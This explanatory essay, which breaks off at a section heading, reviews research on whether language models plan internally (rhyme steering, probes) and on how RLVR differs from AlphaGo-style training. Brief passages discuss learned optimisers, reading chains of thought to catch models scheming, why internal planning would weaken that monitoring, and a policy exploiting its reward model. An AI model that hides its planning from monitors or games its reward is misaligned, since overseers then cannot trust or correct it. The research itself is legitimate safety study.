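| Internal look-ahead | A network settles on a rhyme before it writes the line leading up to it | Changing the network's representation of the rhyme changes both the rhyme and the words before it |
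| Behaviour that only looks planned | A habit or a memorised sequence leads to a good result | Good results, but no sign that the model computed a consequence when it chose |

The search a model writes out does not always determine its answer, as with the chess model whose reasoning stopped matching its moves. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) mentions experiments in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer and the models then wrote reasoning to justify it. Those models had apparently settled on the answer before writing the reasoning.

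*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for internal look-ahead. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words in between so that the later word fits. In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", for example, a model may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", but it would write "is" whatever the capital was, so this is only forward planning.

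Many earlier studies used a weaker test, training a probe, a small classifier that reads information from a network's internal activity, to predict a later word. But a probe could also predict the later output of a model that just counts 0, 2, 4, 6. Hanna and Ameisen had models continue a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal. For some models, a probe could predict the animal fairly well from the activity at the end of the prompt. They then replaced that activity with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The output switched to that different animal in fewer than 10% of cases, so the information the probe read had little effect on what the model wrote.

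Internal look-ahead is also limited because a standard language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. Sceptics cited by Maar and colleagues argue that such a system cannot reason in a principled way on its own. Written search partly avoids this limit because the model can spend more tokens on a harder problem.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

The best-known evidence of internal look-ahead comes from Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found a representation of "rabbit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed it, the model often wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. They could also make the line end in "green", which doesn't rhyme. Changing the planned word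 also changed the words leading up to it, so the experiment meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions.

However, this evidence comes from a few examples in one closed model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model had also been through post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, so the look-ahead could have come from pretraining, post-training or both.

Maar and colleagues therefore tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including base and instruction-tuned versions. They calculated the average difference in internal activity between lines that end in one rhyme (such as "pain") and lines that end in another (such as "sick"). Then they added that difference at a single token near the end of the first line and let the model write the second line.

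In one example, the first line ended in "wing" and the model normally continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Steering changed the rhyme in both base and tuned models, though it worked less well in the weakest base models. Larger models and tuned models generally rhymed better and showed more signs of planning.

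This result is weaker evidence of planning than it looks, because the steering worked most consistently on the last word of the first line, which already contains the rhyme. A model could choose its rhyme only near the end of the second line, when it attends to that word. Editing the word would then change the rhyme without any planning. The line break is a better place to test, because the model has processed the first line but has not yet started the second.

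Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, ran that test. In the largest Qwen3, Llama-3 and Gemma-3 models, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the model's activity at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in up to 63% of attempts, while Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did. The 63% figure is based on only five pairs of prompts and has a confidence interval of 48% to 78%, but the difference between the models is clear.

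Maar and colleagues found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect in only two models, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, but it did so in both the base and the tuned versions. This is probably the best evidence that imitation alone can produce look-ahead, since the base versions had no post-training. Their pretraining text may have included some output from tuned models, as DeepSeek's did, but learning from that text is still imitation.

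The evidence for backward planning is mixed. Maar and colleagues deleted the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had each model fill in the missing word. All the models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the middle of the line led towards that rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen found little backward planning in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. When they steered a model towards a new rhyme, it reached that rhyme equally often whether the middle words were the original ones or had been written under steering.

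The results may disagree because the tests differed. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so the middle words were the only clue to the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards the new rhyme, so the middle words added little. The middle words may therefore carry information about the rhyme that the model hardly needs.

### How much does tuning add?

Hanna and Ameisen found clearer backward planning over very short distances. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". The smallest Qwen-3 models always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model usually got "an" right. Suppressing its internal features for the upcoming noun made "an" less likely. In models that had wrongly chosen "a", strengthening those features made "an" more likely.

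Most of these experiments used tuned models, but Hanna and Ameisen also compared tuned and base versions. The base models were slightly better at choosing between "a" and "an". The tuned models were much better at continuing "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" with "is", which requires working out that one dog remains. The base models could do the subtraction but often failed to use the result in time to choose the verb. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that each version does better on the kind of text it trained on more, since instruction tuning concentrates on mathematics.

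Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) compared the base and tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B on short programming tasks in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*. They counted a model as planning if an internal feature pointed to a later token and suppressing that feature changed the next token, changed something in between and removed the later token. If the feature mattered only immediately before the later token, they called it improvisation. Their method could classify 24 of the first 60 tasks that the tuned model solved.

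| Tasks, by how the tuned model solved them | Solved by the tuned model | Solved by the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 13 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Improvisation | 11 of 11 | 11 of 11 |

The tuned model has a perfect score because Nainani and colleagues chose only tasks it could solve, so the base model's failures are more informative. It failed six of the 24 tasks, and all six were planning tasks. If the failures had fallen at random, this would happen only about 1.3% of the time, but the planning tasks may have been harder.

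The base model often planned on these tasks too, but towards the wrong token. In one task, the program had to return the largest number that can be formed from a list of digits. The tuned model planned to sort the digits, whereas the base model planned to use "max" and never sorted them. In another, the base model had features for both a correct formula and an incorrect one, and suppressing the features for the incorrect formula produced the right program. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refined planning that was already present in the base model.

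Instruction tuning usually mixes imitation with reinforcement, so none of these comparisons isolates RLVR. Hanna and Ameisen suggest, but did not test, a reason why reinforcement might add something. In pretraining, the human text supplies the correct token after every prediction (teacher forcing). A model that gives "an" a probability of 20% incurs a loss of $-\ln 0.2 \approx 1.6$ on that token, but the text then supplies "an", and the model can still predict "accountant" perfectly. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from its own mistake. An early wrong step in a 39-step plan may lose it the whole reward, so there is more pressure to look ahead.

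### Why exploration helps with finding paths

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studies reinforcement in a setting simple enough to analyse mathematically. The model is given a starting point and a target in a network of 100 points with one-way connections, and has to write out a path between them. It first learned by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) from ten randomly generated paths for each of about 20% of the possible pairs of points. The tests used other pairs.

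The theory assumes that the model's choice of next point depends only on the current point $j$ and the target $i$. Let $N_{i,j,k}$ be the number of times the training paths go from $j$ to $k$ on the way to $i$. The best solution for SFT gives point $k$ the probability

$$P(k \mid i,j)=\frac{N_{i,j,k}}{\sum_{k'}N_{i,j,k'}}$$

SFT therefore learns which points occurred together in the examples. Suppose the examples include a path from S through B to T, but none that passes through A on the way to T. Other paths show that S connects to A and that A connects to T. A person could combine these facts to find the route from S through A to T. The formula gives that route zero probability from S. If the model starts at A, all the relevant counts are zero, so its choice is arbitrary.

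In practice, a trained network gives unseen steps a small probability, so during reinforcement learning the model may occasionally try the route through A. The checker accepts this route, so training makes it more likely. The model also learns how to get from A to T, a pair it may never have practised. Wang and colleagues prove that with rewards of 1 and 0 and no penalty for drift, the policy gradient has the same loss as SFT on the correct paths the model has just produced. Reinforcement learning has an advantage because the model keeps adding new examples. In their experiments, further SFT on the original paths lowered accuracy on new pairs, while reinforcement learning raised it.

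Reinforcement without a drift penalty eventually left the model with only one path for each pair. In the simple model of two solutions discussed earlier, the average pressure towards the more common one disappears once every attempt succeeds. Wang and colleagues show that variety can keep falling even then, because each update still favours whichever path the model happened to sample. If $n$ next points are valid and $f_k$ is the model's score for point $k$, the distance from an even spread over them is

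$$D=\log\sum_k e^{f_k}-\frac{1}{n}\sum_k f_k-\log n$$

This function is convex (it curves upwards), so random changes to the scores that average zero increase $D$ on average. As variety fell, accuracy on new pairs eventually fell too. A penalty for drift preserved more variety but limited accuracy on the training pairs.

The result for perfect accuracy doesn't directly apply to GRPO, which learns nothing from a group in which every attempt succeeds. A model trained with GRPO can still produce less varied outputs before it reaches that point, as happened on Countdown.

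Wang and colleagues also tried Q-learning, which trains a network to estimate how much reward each possible step will lead to. They rewarded the model for reaching the target and penalised it for moving between unconnected points. For a next point $k$ other than the target itself, the score then approaches

$$A_{jk}+R_{ik}-1$$

where $A_{jk}$ is 1 if $j$ connects to $k$, and $R_{ik}$ is 1 if the target $i$ can be reached from $k$. Every good next step gets the same score, so the model keeps several routes, and it was more accurate on new pairs than the policy-gradient model. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only complete correct paths, Q-learning collapsed to almost zero accuracy. Its advantage therefore depends on having a check for each step, which ordinary mathematics problems don't supply.

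Even the best of these models probably doesn't look ahead when it chooses a step. It learned during training which points lead to which targets, so it can choose a step from the current point and the target, much like looking up an entry in a table. It also has only one layer, which leaves little room for a search. The study is good evidence that reinforcement can improve planned behaviour, but it gives little reason to think that the network searches.

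### What a better Blocksworld score would show

In Blocksworld, a standard planning test, a solver moves blocks one at a time to turn one arrangement of stacks into another. It can't pick up a block that has another on top. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) attributes standard language models' failures on more than a few blocks to difficulty keeping track of the arrangement and recovering from a bad move. The paper's own 9,132 tasks use 3 to 12 blocks and have plans of 3 to 39 actions.

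Wang and colleagues also applied their theory to Blocksworld by treating each arrangement of blocks as a point and each legal move as a connection. After SFT, their network had learned some rarer moves poorly, although every move appeared in the training data. Both kinds of reinforcement learning captured the moves better. This extends the path-finding result to a familiar test. However, the network is a one-layer model that sees only symbols, so the result is weak evidence of how much RLVR adds to a full language model.

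A full model could also score well on Blocksworld without looking ahead. It can put every block on the table, then build the target stacks from the bottom up, which always works if it keeps track of the blocks. RLVR could therefore raise the share of valid plans just by making a model better at tracking the blocks. Finding the shortest plans would be stronger evidence of look-ahead.

*A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) tests whether models that plan well can also tell valid actions from invalid ones, and whether their internal activity encodes facts about the current state of the planning problem. Running these tests before and after RLVR would show whether a better planning score comes with better tracking of that state.

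Developers already train planners by imitation first and reinforcement second. *SLoSa* (2026) describes robot planners that learn from verified plans by SFT and then train with GRPO, using a formal verifier for the reward. According to the paper, GRPO is added because SFT does not learn directly from the model's own failures. If an action breaks a rule, the method turns the rest of the task into a new problem that starts just before the mistake. Training begins mostly with short plans and gradually adds longer ones. Researchers would have to sample the models from before and after the reinforcement stage many times to find out whether it widened the range of problems they can solve.

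Game-playing networks provide stronger evidence that training can produce internal look-ahead without human examples. Nainani and colleagues summarise two studies. Jenner and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess network that learned from the results of search, much as AlphaGo Zero did. They found that it internally represented the best moves up to three moves ahead, counting both sides. Bush and colleagues found that an agent trained by reinforcement alone internally represented the box moves it needed in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes but not pull them. A box pushed into a corner is stuck for good, so looking ahead matters more in Sokoban than in Blocksworld. The Sokoban result is clearer evidence for reinforcement, because the chess network had a search procedure to imitate. Each network practised only one game, and neither had to learn language.

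### When would a learned optimiser appear?

AI safety researchers use the term learned optimiser, or mesa-optimiser, for a network that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. The network would have to compare options by what they lead to, ideally for goals it had not practised, so representing a rhyme in advance isn't enough. Claude 3.5 Haiku came a little closer than the open models, since it represented both "rabbit" and "habit" before it wrote the line, but that doesn't show that it worked out what each would lead to.

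If imitation is enough to produce planning, a learned optimiser could appear during pretraining, before the model has received any reward. People plan much of what they write, so predicting their text well may require some of the same computation. Such an optimiser would probably pursue different goals depending on whose writing it was continuing. Developers would need to check base models for learned optimisers, probably starting with larger ones, since look-ahead increases with size.

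But the look-ahead found so far does not resemble a general optimiser. Hanna and Ameisen found different mechanisms for choosing an article and for completing a couplet. Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that carried the rhyme contributed little when the same model answered questions. These models seem to have learned separate tricks for common situations, as one would expect if each trick reduces the pretraining loss a little.

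If this general kind of look-ahead requires reinforcement, the optimiser could appear later even if every inspection of the base model found nothing. The optimiser's goal would more likely be related to the reward, because one reward would shape its behaviour across many tasks. It might also appear suddenly, as the ability to solve Manufactoria puzzles did. The Sokoban agent shows that reinforcement can produce internal planning, but not that a pretrained language model would develop it under RLVR.

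The evidence fits a combination of imitation and reinforcement somewhat better than either alone. Base models already have some look-ahead and some habits needed for written search, such as checking and backtracking, and later training makes them more reliable. A learned optimiser could then appear early in reinforcement learning, since strengthening existing behaviour takes fewer successes than discovering new behaviour. Inspecting the base model would reveal these abilities but might not show how they would work together.

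A model can search by writing out a chain of thought, even if its network does no search when computing each token. People can read that search, at least when the text faithfully reflects the model's reasoning. Hanna and Ameisen point out that earlier researchers detected models scheming, or working towards secret goals, by reading their chains of thought. Strong internal planning would make this method less reliable. Hanna and Ameisen saw little complex planning in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, but results from models this small are weak evidence about the leading systems of 2026.

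Developers could test these possibilities by saving checkpoints throughout pretraining, SFT and RLVR and running the same interventions on each. If changing a planned step began to alter the steps before it only after RLVR started, that would be strong evidence that the ability to plan comes from reinforcement. If the effect was already present before RLVR and RLVR only strengthened it, the ability would come mostly from imitation.

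## Where does the comparison with Go break down?

The networks that learned to look ahead in chess and Sokoban had exact rules, a clear reward and almost unlimited practice. Language models rarely have all three. Six differences between Go and language affect what we can predict from AlphaGo, and researchers have tried to remove most of them. Some are inherent to language, and others come only from how developers currently train models.

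| Difference | AlphaGo Zero | Standard RLVR | Could better methods remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Finds a better move to copy in every position | None outside the model's own text | Yes in formal mathematics, unclear elsewhere |
| Credit | A training target for every move | One verdict for a whole response | Mostly |
| Starting point | Random play produces winners | Random text earns almost nothing | Not for tasks in human language |
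| Opponents | Get stronger with the program | A fixed set of problems | Partly |
| Reward | The rules decide every game | Many tasks have no reliable check | Only for some tasks |
| Breadth of the imitation stage | None (AlphaGo used one server's games) | Trillions of tokens on every subject | No, and the effect is uncertain |

### A better move to copy in every position

In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Eric Jang* (May 2026), Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo during a sabbatical, explains why search was so effective for training. MCTS searches for an improvement on each move separately, without having to work out which moves won the game, so even a lost game provides hundreds of useful examples. Standard RLVR, by contrast, can only make a whole response more or less probable.

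DeepSeek tried to train its language model with the same kind of search. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company prompted the model to tag its reasoning steps so that the search could treat each one as a move. MCTS then looked for answers, guided by a pre-trained value model. DeepSeek trained both models on the results and repeated the process.

DeepSeek's attempt to train a language model with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) failed for two reasons. Text branches far more than a board game, so DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each node, and the model then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model also had to judge unfinished reasoning, which is hard to learn, and its mistakes affected every step of the search. MCTS could still improve answers at test time when paired with a ready-made value model. But the language model and value model did not keep improving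 each other, as AlphaGo Zero's move predictions and value estimates had done to make it strong.

Jang adds a problem with the way MCTS chooses where to look. In position $s$, it follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the average evaluation so far, $P$ is the policy's probability for the move, $c$ is a constant, and $N(s)$ and $N(s,a)$ count the visits to the position and to the move. Suppose $c=1$, $P$ is 10% and the search has visited the position 100 times. An untried move gets a bonus of 1, which falls to 0.1 after nine visits. By then $Q$ averages nine evaluations, so a single bad estimate matters less.

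The rule only works if the search returns to the same moves, but Jang points out that a language model will almost never sample the same continuation twice. If a reasoning step has 50 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 80%, it will repeat the step about once in 70,000 tries. So almost every branch is new and has only one, noisy evaluation. A search over single tokens would return to the same branches more often, but its tree would be thousands of levels deep. Jang also suspects that the rule would be too greedy and favour obvious thoughts that are correct but don't solve the problem.

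None of this rules out search for language models in principle. DeepSeek states that its failure doesn't show that MCTS cannot work, and Jang considers the question open. He expects researchers to return to some form of forward search, and thinks it suits mathematics better than business negotiation, for example. Of the two obstacles, the value model is probably the more serious. Jang notes that even in Go, MCTS can produce worse moves than the policy if the value network misjudges the positions at the ends of the search tree. Values are easier to learn in Go because learning can start with late positions, which are simple to judge, and accurate values spread backwards from there. An unfinished chain of thought is harder to judge because the model may still correct a mistake.

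*DeepSearch* (2025) adds Monte Carlo tree search to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in response to reports that gains shrink after thousands of training steps. The paper attributes this to ordinary sampling missing important lines of reasoning. Its search compares the open ends of all branches instead of always restarting from the root, so it should depend less on repeated visits.

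A model can also learn to search in its own chain of thought. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mathematically analyses a simple case in which a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, explores a tree it cannot see in full. The transformer learns through reinforcement when to explore, how to avoid repeats and when to backtrack.

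DeepSeek's results suggest that this kind of search helps in practice. GPT-4o, which does not write long chains of thought, scored 9.3% on AIME 2024 with one attempt and only 13.4% with a majority vote over 64 attempts. R1 scored 79.8% with one attempt. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the gap to separate attempts being unable to build on each other, although the two models differ in many other ways. On a set of competition problems from 2024, R1 wrote fewer than 7,000 tokens for simple problems and more than 18,000 for the hardest.

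Developers could also train a model on the results of its own written search, as AlphaGo Zero did with MCTS. The model would learn to reach the conclusion of a long chain of thought in fewer tokens, and the improved model would then reason at length again.

Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, instead take search from games, where it already works. They trained programs similar to MuZero, a successor of AlphaZero, to play board games against themselves. At selected positions, a program ran 50 simulations, and they turned the results into text that compares the chosen move with an alternative and a likely reply. They checked every line by replaying it in the game. Training Qwen3-4B-Base on this text raised its average on six mathematics benchmarks from 24.1 to 36.6 and its win rate in games it had not practised from 15%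 to 45%.

The 12.5-point gain in mathematics is striking because the training text was only about games, but it is weaker evidence that skill at search carries over than it first appears. Each training example about choosing a move ends with a boxed answer, the usual format in mathematics tests, and Qwen base models can gain many points just by learning to present their answers correctly. Molfetta and colleagues also report that the gain depends on the model.

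### One verdict for thousands of tokens

A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information per attempt. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the average information in a verdict is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A pass/fail verdict carries, on average, 1 bit of information at a success rate of 50%, 0.47 bits at 10%, 0.08 at 1% and 0.011 at 0.1%. At 0.1%, a success carries about 10 bits, but 999 in 1,000 attempts fail, and each failure provides little information because it was already likely. Each response also gets only one verdict, however long it is. R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens per problem on the 2024 competition set, and the reward doesn't indicate which ones mattered.

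Patel, who makes this argument in the interview, compares it with imitation. If a model gives the next token of a worked solution a probability of 80%, seeing that token provides $-\log_2 0.8$, or about 0.32 bits. A solution of 8,793 such tokens provides about 2,800 bits, though many of those bits are about wording rather than mathematics. AlphaGo Zero learned from the search's probabilities for all legal moves, which Jang notes contain more information than the chosen move alone.

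Jang illustrates the problem with two equally strong Go programs that play 100 games of 300 moves each. One wins 51, and its only real improvement was a single better move in one of those games. Training on the winner's moves mixes that move with roughly 30,000 others from which the program learns nothing. When Jang trained a network this way, using only the games it had won, its win rate against KataGo levelled off at about 50%, according to Patel's flashcards for the interview. Jang accepts that millions of games can produce a useful signal. AlphaGo's policy-gradient stage had the same weakness and needed 1.28 million games.

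The shortage of information makes learning inefficient, but it does not limit what a model can eventually learn. AlphaGo Zero's first run had 4.9 million games, whose results contained at most 4.9 million bits. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts, so the verdicts on them could have contained slightly more information. AlphaGo Zero became superhuman with so little outside information because it could work out the rest from the rules by searching. The amount of computation behind each verdict probably matters more than the number of bits in it.

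*DeepSeek-R1* shows how inefficient learning from sparse rewards can be. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, and it reached 47.0% on AIME 2024. The same base model trained only to imitate R1's outputs reached 72.6%, though it had the advantage of learning from a much larger model.

DeepSeek also tried using a learned model to reward individual steps. It found that a step is hard to define in general reasoning, that neither people nor models could judge steps well enough at scale, and that the policy learned to exploit the reward model. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists newer ways of assigning credit within an attempt. One estimates a step's value by sampling continuations of the solution. If 4 of 16 continuations succeed from just before a step and 12 of 16 succeed from just after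 it, the step was probably important. This method needs no human labels, but it requires many extra continuations for every step.

Written feedback can provide a signal at every token. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) describes methods in which a model receives a compiler's error message or another model's critique, and then acts as its own teacher. Training moves the model's ordinary token probabilities towards those it produces with the feedback in context. Of the methods discussed here, this comes closest to AlphaGo Zero's training on the results of search. In the basic version, though, the teacher is only as good as the model's existing ability to interpret the feedback. Because several substitutes are already available, the difficulty of assigning credit looks like a limitation of current methods rather than of language.

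### Random play and random text

Two players who choose random moves will still finish a game of Go, and one of them will win. AlphaGo Zero won about half its games from the start because its opponent was equally bad. Jang reports that 50,000 random games on a small board are enough to train a fairly good value function, though he cautions that this comes from his own unreviewed experiments.

A language model that starts by writing random text would almost never produce a correct answer for reinforcement learning to reward. If a correct answer requires just five particular tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, a model choosing tokens at random would write them with probability $10^{-25}$. Imitation is therefore much harder to drop for language models than it was in Go.

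Training a model by imitation first is not always enough for reinforcement learning to work. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that early reinforcement learning experiments on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters produced no meaningful gains on AIME, a math benchmark. As the models' answers grew longer, they began to repeat themselves. DeepSeek saw large gains only with models of at least 32 billion parameters, and it concludes that reinforcement learning depends heavily on the capacity of the base model.

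Another DeepSeek experiment suggests that the right kind of imitation can partly make up for a model's small size. After about 10,000 reinforcement-learning updates, Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. The starting model came out in August 2024, before the first reasoning models, so it could not have been trained on their chains of thought.

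Whether a system needs imitation in principle depends on the task. A system that works only with formal symbols could start with statements so simple that random steps sometimes prove them, then move on to harder ones. Han and colleagues' proposal to begin with small artificial tasks relies on the same idea. But a system can't learn what an English word means by practicing alone, because the meaning depends on how people use the word. A model that has to understand a request in English therefore needs to learn from people at some point, even if it learns to reason another way.

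### Problems in place of opponents

Self-play gave AlphaGo opponents that improved as it did, but a fixed set of problems doesn't get harder as a language model improves. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tries to make difficulty adjust automatically again by having one language model both invent problems and solve them.

The problems are about short computer programs. For example, the model might write a function that reverses a list and drops the first item, then choose the input 1, 2, 3. Python runs the function and gets 2, 1. The solver may have to predict this output, find an input that produces a given output, or work out the program itself. Because Python calculates the answer, what counts as correct doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

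The solver earns 1 for a right answer. The proposer's basic reward depends on $\bar r$, the share of attempts in which the solver succeeds:

$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \bar r=0 \text{ or } \bar r=1\\ 1-\bar r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The formula seems to favour problems that are almost impossible, but those usually produce no successes and earn nothing. If the solver makes $n$ attempts and has a true success rate of $p$, the proposer's expected reward is

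$$(1-p)-(1-p)^n$$

With eight attempts, this is highest when the solver succeeds about 26% of the time. The best problems to propose are therefore hard but solvable, and they have to get harder as the solver improves.

This method raised the average mathematics scores of two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models by 10.9 and 15.2 points, although they had practised only on programs. The gains for the coding models grew with size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. Zhao and colleagues report an average score across mathematics and programming 1.8 points higher than that of earlier models trained on tens of thousands of human-chosen problems.

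"Absolute zero" refers only to the problems used in reinforcement learning. The models had already been pretrained, so the results do not show that imitation is unnecessary. The tests also measure accuracy, not coverage. The coding model started 3.6 points below the ordinary one in mathematics and finished 0.7 above it, which could mean that training mostly brought out knowledge the model already had.

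A deeper difference is that a model inventing harder programming puzzles may only be getting better at its own puzzles. When AlphaGo Zero got better at beating itself, it also got better at winning at Go, which was what its developers wanted. Checking the puzzle answers with Python ensures that they are correct, but not that the puzzles are worth solving. The gains in mathematics suggest that these puzzles were useful, but with longer training the model might invent puzzles that are complicated without being useful.

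*SPIRAL* (2025) has a language model play multi-turn games against itself, and argues that zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, encourage reasoning. This brings back an opponent, as in Go, but winning these games is only a means to better reasoning, whereas AlphaGo was trained to win at Go itself.

Several systems from 2026 extend self-play to other kinds of task. *Dr. Zero* applies it to search agents, again without training data. Molfetta and colleagues describe two more, SPADE and SCOPE. SPADE develops tasks that a computer can run alongside the agent that solves them, and it chooses tasks partly by how much hints help. In SCOPE, which covers open-ended tasks, one part of the system sets challenges, another looks up information and answers, and a judge model grades the answers against written criteria. Self-play can therefore supply open-ended tasks, but the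 system then depends on the judge model's grading.

### Tasks without a reliable check

The rules of Go determine the winner of every possible game, so a program can try a strategy no person has ever played and still get a correct reward. Most checks for language tasks are reliable only on the kinds of answer their designers expected, and a new strategy may produce other kinds. Karpathy's objection to learned reward models therefore matters most for the prediction that reinforcement learning will find new strategies.

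*DeepSeek-R1* found two kinds of check that resisted exploitation. One uses fixed rules. The other uses a language model to compare an answer with a known correct one, which works well for answers of a phrase or a sentence but not for long or creative writing. The 2024 survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* adds that DeepSeek could introduce learned preference rewards only after R1's fragile reasoning skills were established.

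Gains in checkable subjects don't automatically spread to everything else. As R1-Zero's AIME score rose, its score for following instructions fell to 46.6%, from 58.6% for the base model. The instructions in this test are simple, such as keeping a summary under four sentences. A program could have checked them, but R1-Zero's reward did not include them. There was some transfer, as its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 64.4% to 68.9%.

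Better tools can make more tasks checkable. Developers can write more software tests, translate mathematics into a formal language, or wait for the result of an experiment. Some tasks will still have no equivalent of winning. People disagree about what makes an essay good, and a more accurate judge would not settle that, so better tools cannot remove this difference from Go. A model could still learn to write essays that most readers prefer.

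### How much has imitation left to find?

AlphaGo's policy learned from games on one server, KGS, whereas DeepSeek-V3-Base learned from trillions of tokens of text. The base model may have already read about the mathematical counterpart of a strategy that would be new to a Go program trained on those games. If so, reinforcement learning has less to discover, and it may seem only to sharpen abilities the model already has because pretraining was so thorough.

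This is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how much of the space of useful strategies pretraining covers. The human record of Go also extends far beyond KGS. Silver and colleagues describe it as knowledge from millions of games over thousands of years, yet AlphaGo Zero came to favor corner sequences that nobody had known. Evidently a long human record can leave a lot undiscovered, even in a game with fixed rules. Unlike human players, who learn ladders (capturing sequences that can run across the whole board) early on, AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

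Broad pretraining may also give reinforcement learning more techniques to combine. A model that knows 1,000 techniques can combine them in about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three, and people can have tried only a small fraction of these. The experiments on composition show that reinforcement learning can sometimes teach such combinations. In the chess study by Shen and colleagues, models with more pretraining also improved faster during reinforcement learning, although the gains were mostly in how well they did on a single attempt.

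So breadth probably makes individual techniques harder to discover and combinations of them easier to discover. It is unclear which effect is larger, and this may vary by subject. Better methods wouldn't remove this difference from Go, because developers have no reason to train on less text.

### AlphaProof restores most of the missing parts

AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving system, is the best test of what happens when a language-based system regains the parts that made AlphaGo Zero strong. It writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). A position consists of the facts established so far and the goals still to prove, and a move is a tactic, a short command that advances the proof.

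AlphaProof uses a network with 3 billion parameters to suggest tactics and estimate how hard the rest of the proof will be, and a tree search explores the suggestions. Each tactic subtracts one point, so shorter proofs score higher. When a proof splits into several goals, AlphaProof must prove all of them, and the hardest one determines the value. If two goals need 5 and 8 more tactics, the value is −8, not −13. The number of possible tactics is unlimited, so AlphaProof samples some of them and adds more along promising lines.

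Proving theorems in Lean restores search and an exact reward, and Lean's intermediate states give a value network something clear to evaluate. But AlphaProof still depends on imitation. DeepMind pretrained the network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then fine-tuned it on about 300,000 individual steps from human proofs.

AlphaProof also needed problems from outside. Every Go game starts from the same empty board, and self-play can reach every other position from there. Hubert and colleagues explain that mathematics has no such starting point. They used a language model to translate about a million human problems into 80 million formal statements. Many translations changed a problem's meaning, but this did little harm because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statement.

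For the hardest problems, the system generates many variants of the target problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and trains on them before trying the original again. These variants partly replace the equally strong opponent that self-play provides in Go. On past Olympiad problems and a set from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, extending the search from 2 minutes to 12 hours on one of Google's AI processors raised the share solved by more than 10 percentage points. Training on variants added another 15 points but took hundreds of processor-days per problem.

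AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest problem of the competition. Google DeepMind announced that AlphaProof and a separate geometry system had together solved four of the six problems, which is silver-medal standard. The computation took several days, far longer than human contestants get. The researchers acknowledge limitations on other kinds of difficult problem, according to Nature Asia (2025).

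AlphaProof's training curves are more relevant than its medal to whether reinforcement learning discovers new solutions. By the end of reinforcement learning, AlphaProof solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with only 300 search simulations per problem. Hubert and colleagues report that earlier versions could not reach that level even with vastly more search. If reinforcement learning had only made existing solutions easier to find, an earlier version should have caught up with a large enough search, as Yue and colleagues' base models did with more attempts. This comparison differs somewhat from pass@k, because a weaker network also guides its search less well. Still, the result is good evidence that reinforcement learning can extend what a system proves within a feasible budget when training includes search and an exact check.

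## Do the mathematical results of 2026 show that models have passed beyond imitation?

AlphaProof's developers described its training in detail and compared it with earlier versions, so outsiders can partly tell what reinforcement learning contributed. The most famous mathematical results of 2026 came from general language models at OpenAI and Anthropic. With varying amounts of human help, these models settled questions that mathematicians had been unable to answer for decades. The base models behind them are not public, so it is much harder to tell whether reinforcement learning made these results possible.

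### Three results and how people checked them

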